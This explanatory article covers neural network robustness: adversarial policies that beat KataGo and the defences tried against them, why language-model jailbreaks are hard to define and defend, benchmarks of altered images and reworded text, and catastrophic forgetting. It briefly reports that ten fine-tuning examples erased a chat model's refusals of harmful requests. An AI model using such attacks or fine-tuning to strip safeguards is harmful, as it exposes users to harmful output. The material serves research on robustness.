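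KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses the network to look ahead. Search is measured in "visits" per move, roughly the number of positions examined. With 64 visits, KataGo's play is already superhuman.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. When KataGo played without search, the first attacker won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early and lose on points. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo.

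Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early and trained the attacker again. The attacker found a different weakness. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo failed to protect, and then captured the whole ring. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. The attacker itself plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. Human experts have learned the ring strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs.

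Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had introduced the first in late 2022 by starting a small share of practice games from hand-written ring positions. For the second, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo.

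The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a network relying on local patterns might misjudge whether a large ring of stones was safe.

The table gives results from Tseng and colleagues, except for the 27%, which comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by their organisation, FAR.AI.

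| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
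| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained ring attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks KataGo had already met but failed against attackers trained afterwards. Training on hand-written positions stopped the original attacker from winning at all, and in the nine-round scheme each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained that ring positions differ in many ways, such as the size of the ring, whether the stones inside can survive and how many empty points each group has left. These positions rarely occur when KataGo plays itself, so the network has few examples to learn a general rule from. Each attacker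 probably finds one or two of the many resulting flaws, and training against it repairs only those.

The transformer also learned by playing itself, and it failed in the same way. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design did not cause the weakness. They suspect self-play, though they can't rule out a more general problem with deep learning.

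The "gift" attack exploits a separate flaw. KataGo gives up two stones in a position where a rule against repeating the board stops it from recapturing. When KataGo's developer changed that rule, the network's predictions for these positions stayed the same. The rule rarely affects a game, so the network may have learned to ignore it. More search corrects this error fairly easily because the problem appears only two or three moves ahead.

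The defences did increase the computing needed for an attack. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits, even after training that would have taken a single graphics processor almost four years. Most successful attackers still needed only a fraction of the computing that went into the program they beat.

No one has demonstrated a later fix. KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new attacks to the training data in February 2024, but the May 2024 network still lost to the larger ring. According to the project's update log, KataGo switched its main training run to transformers in August 2026, and these are stronger than all its earlier networks. The log contains no test against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was weaker than the new ones, so its failure doesn't prove that they are vulnerable too, but it is a reason not to assume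 that they are safe.

### Are language models harder to defend?

In Go it is always clear who has won, and the image tests set an exact limit on how much the attacker can change an image. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models usually has neither a clear measure of success nor an exact limit on the attacker, which makes the problem harder to define, solve and measure. One of their main examples is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards.

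"Harmful" has no formal definition, so people can disagree about whether an attack has succeeded. Text attacks also have no natural equivalent of the pixel budget. Researchers limit how much an attack can change an image because if a picture of a cat becomes a picture of a dog, "dog" is the correct answer. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the input was, so any text could be an attack.

Both of the main defences for images work less well for text. Adversarial training requires an automatic way to find attacks close to the worst case, but text consists of separate tokens, which a program cannot adjust by tiny amounts along a gradient. Skilled people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do, so developers mostly train models on attacks they already know about. A certificate like the one from randomised smoothing requires a limit on the size of the change, but attackers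 can change text as much as they like.

Measurement is harder too. Researchers often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and that judge makes mistakes. A defence that filters answers in a similar way can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same harmful answers as the judge. A model that refuses every request would also look perfectly safe, so a fair test has to measure usefulness as well. Companies often change their models without announcing it, which makes experiments hard to repeat.

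I think the best reply is that an imperfect defence can still be valuable. Developers can surround a model with filters and other safeguards so that an attack must get past several of them, and newer models appear harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that such systems have protected users and that average performance may be improving, but they argue that worst-case security has barely improved and that secrecy about the safeguards prevents outsiders from testing them properly.

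Whether an imperfect defence is good enough depends on how many attempts an attacker can make and how much harm one success would do. Suppose a defence stops all but one attack in 10,000. That would be excellent protection against someone who tries once, but someone who can make 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

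## How far does accuracy fall when nobody is attacking?

Most unusual inputs arise in ordinary use, without an attacker. Rain falls on a camera lens, a user phrases a question oddly, or a hospital installs a network trained on another hospital's scans. A mismatch between the data a network was trained on and the data it receives in use is called a distribution shift. In the simplest kind, the inputs change but the correct answers stay the same. For example, the correct label for a photograph of a bus is still "bus" when the photograph is blurred.

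The loss of accuracy ranges from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Its size depends more on whether the change to the input affects the cues the network relies on than on how bad the input looks to a person.

### Shortcuts

Training rewards any cue that predicts the label, even one unrelated to the object. This can lead networks to learn shortcuts, which are rules that work on the training data and similar test data but fail when conditions change. Robert Geirhos and colleagues popularised the term in 2020. In 2019, they had found that networks trained on ImageNet relied more on an object's texture than on its shape. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) links this reliance to the trouble such networks have with blurred pictures, because blur removes the fine detail that makes up texture.

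Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels using equal numbers of photographs of each. In these photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass and 95% of the camels stand on sand. The animals are often small or partly hidden, so the network classifies their shape correctly only 90% of the time. Suppose also that errors in the two cues, background and shape, are unrelated.

Grass then favours "cow" by odds of 19 to 1, and a camel's shape favours "camel" by 9 to 1. For a camel on grass, the combined odds are 19 to 9 in favour of "cow", a probability of 68%. The network follows the background whenever the two cues disagree, so it is right on 95% of the training photographs. Using shape alone would give 90%, so training favours the background. The network also scores 95% on test photographs from the same source.

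Now a zoo uses the network on equal numbers of cows and camels, all standing on grass. The network classifies every animal as a cow, so its accuracy drops to 50%, whereas classifying by shape alone would still have been 90% accurate.

Real networks can take a shortcut even when a better cue is available. Sagawa and colleagues' waterbird classifier often misclassified new images of waterbirds on land, so it had apparently memorised the few in its training data instead of learning to ignore the background.

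### Altered pictures

In a 2018 study, Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated three-dimensional computer models of familiar objects, such as school buses, and showed the resulting pictures to a standard image classifier. It recognised the objects in their usual positions but misclassified them in 97% of the possible poses.

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, the first widely used benchmark for damaged pictures. It contains ImageNet test pictures altered by noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage such as heavy compression, each at five strengths. Many networks that classified the original pictures well did poorly on the damaged versions.

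Newer networks score much higher on ImageNet-C, but they learn from huge collections of web pictures that already include blurred and badly compressed ones. The higher scores therefore don't show that these networks cope better with unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six distortions that rarely occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph from small tiles of other pictures.

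One large network correctly sorted 99.8% of undistorted pictures into 16 categories. It scored 45.2% on the tiled pictures and 24.6% on pictures partly covered with "stickers" cut from other images. After further training on pictures with the same distortions, its scores rose to 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted pictures contained enough information to classify many more of them correctly. But the retrained network may have learned quirks of those distortions, so its scores don't show how well a network could do on distortions it has never seen.

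The most detailed results for vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, come from Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*. They tested 11 models on 49 kinds of alteration. They applied 42 of these at three strengths each. The other seven, such as flipping the picture, have no adjustable strength, so there were 133 settings in total.

The table shows the average drop in accuracy for nine of the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench mostly tests how well a model recognizes what is in a picture, while MMMU-Pro requires more expert knowledge and reasoning.

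| Alteration | Points lost on MMBench | Points lost on MMMU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Automatic contrast adjustment | 0.0 | −0.2 (a slight gain) |
| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |

Glass blur shuffles nearby pixels, as if the picture were seen through frosted glass. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy on MMBench by 8.1 points, while strong darkening lowered it by only 1.6. Flipping the picture vertically caused a larger drop than 39 of the 42 other alterations at full strength.

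The largest loss for any model was 33.9 points. The most harmful alterations included elastic distortion, which bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber, and a form of resampling, in which software recalculates pixels as it resizes an image. At full strength, this resampling removed about two-thirds of the benefit of having the picture.

Saxena and colleagues calculated that benefit by also asking the questions without any picture. Removing the pictures lowered accuracy by 47 points on MMBench but by only 12 on MMMU-Pro. The models therefore made little use of MMMU-Pro's pictures, which partly explains why altering them caused smaller losses there. One model did slightly better on average with altered pictures than with the originals.

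Most mild alterations did little harm. Depending on the model, 64% to 90% of them lowered the MMBench score by no more than one point. An average over all 133 settings would therefore hide the few that do more harm. A company that resizes every picture before passing it to a model needs to know how resampling in particular affects accuracy.

Some of the accuracy lost on flipped images may not reflect brittleness, which concerns changes that should not matter. Saxena and colleagues kept the questions and answers the same, but a left-right flip changes the correct answer to "What is on the left?", and either flip makes writing harder to read. This objection does not apply to glass blur, or to resampling unless it destroys details that the question asks about.

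Saxena and colleagues suspect, but did not directly test, that the weakness comes from how vision transformers cut a picture into small square patches. Glass blur and elastic distortion rearrange what is inside the patches, while darkening leaves everything in place. Larger models were not clearly more robust, since the largest Qwen model lost 29.4 points in its worst case and the smallest lost 26.3.

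All 11 models are fairly small and openly available, with 4 to 30 billion weights. There is less evidence on leading closed models, but the pattern is similar. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to describe charts from scientific papers and scored the descriptions from 0 to 100 for accuracy, completeness and clarity.

| Model | Original chart | With noise | Low contrast | Rotated |
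| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 91.3 | 87.0 | 70.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 90.2 | 85.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (small, open) | 78.9 | 80.1 | 76.0 | 61.9 |

The two closed models gave much better descriptions than the small one, but their scores fell by at least as many points when the charts were rotated. They left out information and attached labels to the wrong parts of the chart. The original scores come from 250 charts and the others from a subset of 100, which could explain a difference of a point or two but not a loss of about 20. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

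### Do people fail too?

People also misread damaged pictures, so a falling score alone doesn't show a weakness specific to machines. To compare the two, Li and colleagues tested 19 people and 58 image models on their six new distortions. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions. They were far ahead on pictures covered with stickers or geometric shapes, but people beat every model on the strongest version of a distortion that rebuilds the picture from bent vertical lines.

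The comparison favours the models somewhat, because it takes the best of 58 models and the best of only 19 people, who also had little time. Still, the result is a large change from a few years earlier, when people did far better than any network on distorted pictures. The objection is largely right for recognising a single object in a damaged photograph.

The errors themselves remain different. Researchers measure how far two observers fail on the same pictures with a quantity called error consistency:

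κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both observers are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 68% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 84%, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A κ of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures.

Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 when comparing people with models. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) add a baseline by also comparing people with one another. They used an existing set of pictures with 65 combinations of distortion and strength, which they grouped by how hard people found them. People's errors overlapped more with other people's than with any type of model's. Among the models, vision-language models most consistently came closest to the human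 pattern.

This difference matters when a person supervises a machine. If both found the same pictures difficult, the supervisor could guess when to check the machine's answer. Because their errors differ, the machine may get a picture wrong that looks easy to the supervisor. But the difference also means that they can catch each other's mistakes.

People still clearly outperform neural networks on some tasks that depend on spatial arrangement. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026), nine people judged whether one picture of a letter was a rotated copy of another. They got every answer right, even in scripts such as Armenian and Malayalam, and took less than three seconds on average.

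*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine open models could usually tell whether an object had rotated, averaging 84.2% accuracy. When asked whether it had turned less than, exactly, or more than 90 degrees, they scored 37.1%, close to the 33.3% expected from guessing. People scored 93.3%. Closed models did better than open ones but showed the same gap between detecting a rotation and measuring it.

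GPT-5.5, a newer closed model, also did badly on pictures whose subject becomes visible only when the viewer combines many local cues. In *GestaltBench* (2026), it identified 18.3% of 60 such pictures, while two people given the same form averaged 66.7%. However, the best model beat the human average on one of the benchmark's 12 types of picture.

### Changed wording

A language model can be sensitive to changes that don't affect a text's meaning. A new name or a different order of facts produces a different sequence of tokens, and the network has to learn from examples that texts with the same meaning should receive the same answer. A model that has memorised a published question may also rely on its exact wording as a shortcut.

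Tests often use school maths problems because the answers are easy to check. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) introduced a test that adds irrelevant details to these problems, such as a character's shoe size. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from a popular collection and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They reported lower accuracy on the new versions across 25 models and suggested that the models were matching patterns instead of reasoning.

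A separate test used problems with added statements that seemed relevant but weren't. Suppose Mia picks 40 apples on Friday and 50 on Saturday, and five of them are small. The total is 90, but a model that wrongly uses the detail about size subtracts five and answers 85. Most of the models made this kind of mistake.

The result for names and numbers has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated that test on 20 of the open models. Using a method that accounts for differences in difficulty between the problems, they found a statistically significant change in only eight models. With 100 questions, a model that can solve 80% of such problems will often score anywhere from 76% to 84% by chance.

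They also found that the new versions tended to contain larger numbers. Once they allowed for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight. Larger numbers also stopped making a measurable difference when the models wrote short programs to do the calculations. Some of the apparent reasoning failures were therefore probably arithmetic errors.

The other 12 models may still have lost some accuracy, since a test with so few original problems can miss small effects. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and any model released after the original study. Their result weakens the general claim that language models fail when names and numbers are changed, but it doesn't measure how current reasoning models perform.

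The evidence that irrelevant sentences reduce accuracy is stronger, at least in smaller models. *DAGGER* (2026) added distracting details to maths problems in Bengali. Standard models lost up to 40.7 percentage points, a fall from 53.7% to 13.0%. Models trained to reason at length did better but still lost between 14 and 20 points, and they used about five times as many tokens.

The content of the added sentence matters somewhat. In *DAGGER*, the most disruptive details gave quantities for a different person or thing in the problem. Standard models had error rates of 46% to 94% on problems with these details. Other kinds of distracting detail produced error rates of 24% to 86%.

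For stronger models, the average effect of irrelevant text has nearly disappeared. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before questions from four benchmarks. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any benchmark, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1.

These averages hide larger changes on individual questions. If a model's chance of answering one question correctly falls from 90% to 40% while its chance on another rises from 40% to 90%, its average accuracy stays the same. Zhang and colleagues measured these changes by asking each question 20 times with the extra text and 20 times without it. Δᵢ is the change in the share of correct answers to question i. The average of Δᵢ over all questions is the usual change in accuracy, while the average of |Δᵢ| ignores the direction of each change, so gains and losses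 can't cancel out.

The table gives their results for MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions. The last two columns subtract an estimate of the changes that random variation alone would produce.

| Model, without reasoning | Accuracy before | Change in accuracy | Average size of change per question | Average loss on the worst-affected tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
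| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The affected questions differed from model to model, with no correlation on average, so a user can't identify them by looking for badly written questions. Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect. More natural material, such as random web pages or earlier questions on other subjects, also changed the answers. The result is therefore relevant to agents, which often work with long records of earlier steps.

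A small amount of written reasoning greatly reduced GPT-5.4's loss of accuracy and mostly closed its gap with GPT-5.5. More reasoning did not keep reducing the losses on the worst-affected questions. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 made few calculation errors but still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule.

A chess experiment shows how much the order of information can matter. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six language models 500 chess positions without pawns, then the same positions rotated by half a turn. Without pawns, which move in only one direction, the rotation should not affect who is winning. But the rotation reverses the order of the pieces in the standard text notation, which lists them row by row.

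No model gave similar scores to both versions of a position in more than 10.6% of the pairs. Hu and colleagues counted scores as similar if they differed by no more than about the value of a knight or bishop. In 1,324 answers, the models rejected a legal rotated position as illegal or impossible. In 818 answers, they said this was because one side had more than one king. Each side always had exactly one, so the models had apparently misread the position before they could judge it.

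Changing the format but not the arrangement had much less effect. When Hu and colleagues took positions from real games and replaced the notation with a description in ordinary English, the two scores were similar in 54.2% to 97.4% of cases, depending on the model.

The rotated positions were unusual in other ways, because Hu and colleagues had removed the pawns from randomly played games. In 223 pairs, the original also allowed castling, a special king move that was no longer possible after the rotation. A chess engine confirmed that the two versions were still about equally good. The models declined to score 1,367 of the rotated versions but only 355 of the originals, so odd positions alone do not explain the result. Five of the six models answered without written reasoning. The sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, used it and also failed, but properly testing whether reasoning helps would require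 running the same model with and without it.

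## Why does learning something new damage what was learned before?

Catastrophic forgetting happens because new training changes the same weights that store old abilities. It occurs during training, unlike brittleness, which appears while a network is in use and its weights are fixed. The update rule lowers the loss only on the current training data, so nothing in the rule preserves an old ability that the data doesn't require.

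### The first demonstrations

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit addition facts that involve the number one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1. Once it answered them all correctly, they trained it only on the 17 facts that involve the number two. Within five rounds of the new training, accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20%, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was zero.

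Researchers already knew that new learning would disturb old learning in such networks, but most expected the effect to be mild, as it is in people. McCloskey and Cohen tested this by repeating a 1959 human experiment with a network. In the original, volunteers learned a list of nonsense syllables paired with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. According to McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, people could still recall more than half of the first list after learning the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second list right.

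The forgetting came from learning the two lists one after the other. The network had enough capacity for both, because it learned both when McCloskey and Cohen mixed them together. It also had an extra input showing which list to use, so it had the information it needed to keep them apart.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that had to recognise items they had studied. These networks learned to reproduce each item as their output, and a close copy counted as recognition. As training went on, they sometimes became worse at telling studied items from new ones, whereas people usually get better with more study. French explains that this can happen because a network that has learned to copy enough patterns will copy almost any pattern, including new ones. Ratcliff tried several variants of the network, including one with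 prior knowledge, but none solved these problems.

French attributes the forgetting to overlap in the networks' internal representations. Each item activates many units, and each unit helps represent many items. This overlap lets a network apply what it has learned about robins to sparrows, but a weight change made for one item also affects the others. Several early remedies reduced forgetting by making fewer units respond to each item, but the networks then generalised less well to new items.

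### An example with two weights

A model with only two weights can forget in this way. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The old task is to output 2 when the input is (1, 1). The weights (1, 1) do this, as does any other pair that adds up to 2. The new task is to output 0 when the input is (1, 0).

If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient for one example is

(output − target) × (x₁, x₂)

In the new task x₂ is 0, so the slope for w₂ is always zero and training changes only w₁. w₁ falls to 0, leaving the weights at (0, 1). The answer to the new task is now correct, but the answer to the old task has dropped from 2 to 1.

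The weights (0, 2) would have solved both tasks. Training on both examples together reaches them, but training on the new example alone can't, because it never changes w₂. McCloskey and Cohen's network likewise learned both lists when they mixed the lists together.

Now suppose the new task is to answer 2 when the input is (1, −1). Each update raises w₁ by exactly as much as it lowers w₂. Their sum stays at 2, so the old answer never changes, and the weights settle at (2, 0), which solves both tasks.

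The two cases differ in how much the new input overlaps with the old one. The dot product measures this overlap by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For a learning rate η, one update changes the old output by

−η × (new output − new target) × (x_old · x_new)

Learning something new can damage earlier learning when the two overlap. The dot product measures this overlap: it is 1 for (1, 1) and (1, 0), but 0 for (1, 1) and (1, −1). In a deep network, the relevant overlap is largely between internal representations. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) use a simplified two-layer model of how language models recall facts to derive that each update on a new fact moves the representation of an old fact in proportion to the overlap between the two.

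### The general case

The same reasoning works for any network if the update is small. A step on the new task moves the weights by −η∇L_new, and the old loss changes by approximately

−η (∇L_old · ∇L_new) + ½ η² (∇L_newᵀ H ∇L_new)

The first term is minus the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. Training on the new task therefore also lowers the old loss if the gradients point in similar directions, and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

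At a minimum of the old loss, ∇L_old is zero, so the first term vanishes whatever the new task is, and the damage depends on the second term. H measures the curvature of the old loss, or how quickly its slopes change as the weights move. A step in a flat direction does almost no harm, but one of the same length in a steeply curved direction can do a lot. In the two-weight example, the old loss is flat only along the direction (1, −1).

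This also explains why the damage starts small and then speeds up. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step towards (0, 1) lowers w₁ to 0.9 and raises the old loss from 0 to only 0.005. The weights have now left the minimum, so the old gradient is no longer zero, and it points partly against the new one. The next step adds 0.013 to the old loss, which is 0.5 by the end of training.

If training moves the weights away from the old minimum in a fixed direction, the damage is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from that minimum, so moving half as far causes about a quarter of the damage. This approximation is reliable only for short distances, since French describes "weight cliffs" in real networks, where a small further move abruptly disrupts earlier learning.

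### Stability and plasticity

A neural network has to change its weights to learn, but those changes can also make it forget. Researchers call the ability to keep old knowledge stability and the ability to learn new things plasticity. A lookup table has a high degree of both because it stores each fact in its own row. However, a row about robins doesn't help answer a question about sparrows, so a table lacks the generalisation that makes neural networks worth training.

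McClelland and colleagues showed the trade-off between learning quickly and keeping old knowledge with a network that had learned facts about eight plants and animals. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they repeated only the penguin facts, the network learned them quickly but began to give the same answers for other animals and, to a lesser extent, for plants. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, the network learned about penguins much more slowly, but its other answers hardly got worse.

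McClelland and colleagues propose that the brain uses two memory systems to learn quickly and keep old knowledge stable. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores new experiences separately from existing knowledge. It later reactivates them many times, in between other experiences, so that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, can absorb them gradually.

Their main evidence comes from brain damage. People with damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas tend to lose recent memories but keep much older ones, and in some severe cases the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In two experiments, rats performed no better than chance if researchers damaged the hippocampal system within a day of learning, but much better if the damage came later. Ordinary fading would make older memories weaker, so this pattern suggests the memories had moved or changed form. It is good evidence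 for gradual transfer, but it doesn't prove that the brain evolved this arrangement to prevent interference.

Brains may sometimes have this problem too. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. They were no faster at returning to 40 seconds than they had been at switching to 8. French says one reasonable interpretation is that they had completely forgotten the original interval. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could switch between them rapidly, which resembles the effect of mixed training in networks.

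### Erased, hidden, or unable to learn

A network that fails at an old task may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped using it. Separately, a network can become worse at learning anything new. Researchers need different tests to tell these three problems apart.

| Problem | Test | Result that indicates it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erased knowledge | Retrain briefly on half of the old facts and test on the other half | The other half stays wrong |
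| Hidden knowledge | Same retraining and test | The other half comes back |
| Lost ability to learn | Train the network and a fresh copy of the same design on the same new task | The fresh copy does better |

An older test measured only how fast a network could relearn the same items. French reports that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything often relearned very quickly, although later work found cases where they did not. Testing on facts left out of the retraining gives clearer evidence, because the network can't have learned those answers during retraining.

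*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to a language model trained on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and universities. The model learned to answer questions about these people, then trained on 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the new training, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. At the start of the new training, the gradients for the old and new questions pointed in opposite directions, which is when the dot-product term does the most damage.

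Zheng and colleagues retrained copies of the model on half of the old questions. A copy taken within the first 150 steps of the new training answered nearly all of the other half correctly, and one taken at the end scored 96%. One invented person's birthday can't be inferred from another's, so most of the facts must have remained in the weights. Zheng and colleagues call this apparent loss spurious forgetting.

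The same test is harder to interpret for a skill. A network that had completely lost the ability to add might relearn it from the retraining examples and then do well on other sums. A fair test would give the same retraining to a network that never had the skill. The same problem affects another of Zheng and colleagues' results. Ten training examples cut a chat model's refusal rate for harmful requests from 100% to 0%, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. The fast recovery suggests that the original safety training had survived, but the model may also have relearned some of the behaviour from the examples.

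The amount of retraining needed to restore knowledge also suggests whether it was hidden or erased. According to *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025), hidden knowledge often returns after training on 50 to 100 examples, whereas erased knowledge requires extensive retraining on the full data.

Both kinds of forgetting can occur in the same training run. Palit and colleagues trained a model on two groups of invented people, drawing each group's home towns and other details from a separate list. They then trained it on new people whose details all came from the second list. The model's recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on that group, and then slowly declined.

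Questions about different people have a similar form, so the model's internal representations of them share a common part. Early training on the new people shifted all the representations together, towards answers on the second list. This hid the facts about the first group but left the differences between them largely intact. The shift shrank once the model had learned the new facts individually. Meanwhile, smaller changes specific to each old fact kept accumulating and caused the later decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift from the model's outputs, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

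They also tested OLMo 2 1B, an openly available language model trained on ordinary text. After it was trained on facts about invented people, its recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered on its own. After it was trained on facts about real products and their manufacturers, recall never recovered, but removing a single direction from the update to each weight matrix brought back most of the lost facts. So a low score that persists through long training does not prove that the knowledge is gone. This result comes from one fairly small model, and the two sets of new facts differed in several ways.

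A network can also lose the ability to learn. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of object apart. They measured accuracy only on the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower the score. The tasks did not get harder, yet accuracy fell from as high as 88% on early tasks to roughly that of a simple linear network by the 2,000th.

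In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues added new classes of pictures five at a time and kept the old ones in the training data. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes the network began to do worse than one trained from scratch on the same pictures. By 100 classes, its accuracy was 5% lower, and many of its units had become almost permanently inactive.

The two-weight model can't reproduce this failure. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) proves that linear models keep their ability to learn through a sequence of tasks, even though they can forget old ones. Preventing forgetting therefore doesn't guarantee that a network can keep learning. Dohare and colleagues didn't run the same systematic tests on large language models, because a single training run would have cost millions of dollars.

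## How much do current language models forget, and what reduces it?

In tests of openly available language models, further training turned between 1% and 29% of benchmark answers from right to wrong. Several methods now prevent most of this loss in a single round of further training, but there is much less evidence about models that go through many rounds.

### Counting lost answers

In an average score, gains on some questions can cancel out losses on others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compared models' answers to the same multiple-choice questions before and after training. They count a question as forgotten if the answer changed from right to wrong, and as gained if it changed from wrong to right.

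Lucky guesses complicate the count, since a model that guesses twice may be right only the first time. Harmon and colleagues subtract an estimate of the lucky answers that turn wrong:

forgetting = F − (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b)

F is the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, a and b are the accuracy before and after training, and k is the number of options per question. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly both before and after training, but 80 right answers became wrong and 80 wrong ones became right. The average score is unchanged, but F is 8%. The formula estimates that about 67 of the original right answers were lucky guesses and that 13 of those turned wrong. Subtracting those 13 lowers the estimate of forgetting from 8% to 6.7%.

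The formula probably subtracts too little, so the figures below may be somewhat too high. It assumes that questions the model had to guess before training are no harder than average afterwards. If the model guesses on the same questions both times, about 50 lucky answers will turn wrong instead of 13, and real forgetting is only 3%.

The table shows the range across models for each kind of training. A base model has had neither instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, nor reasoning training, which teaches it to write out steps before answering.

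| Further training | Models | Forgotten | Gained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction tuning | 9 | 6.7–13.0% | 7.4–11.4% |
| More pre-training on code or maths | 5 | 6.4–12.9% | 4.2–6.3% |
| Reasoning training of a base model | 5 | 5.4–21.4% | 6.7–15.4% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | 5 | 2.6–7.7% | 5.8–9.1% |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | 7 | 1.3–28.8% | 1.4–9.7% |

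Many of the models gained nearly as many correct answers as they lost. After instruction tuning, the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 got 8.0% of the questions wrong that it had previously got right, and 8.9% right that it had previously got wrong. Larger models usually forgot less. The gains were mostly in maths and logic. The largest losses were often in the "culture" category, though it contains only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

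The 28.8% figure is for OpenMath2, a model with 8 billion weights that its developers trained heavily on maths problems. The original model knew the answers to 54.5% of the questions, after allowing for guesses, so OpenMath2 lost more than half of those answers. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure of loss includes answers that a model still knows but no longer gives in a usable form. Some models trained on code, for example, buried their answers in Python programs or gave a number when the test required a letter.

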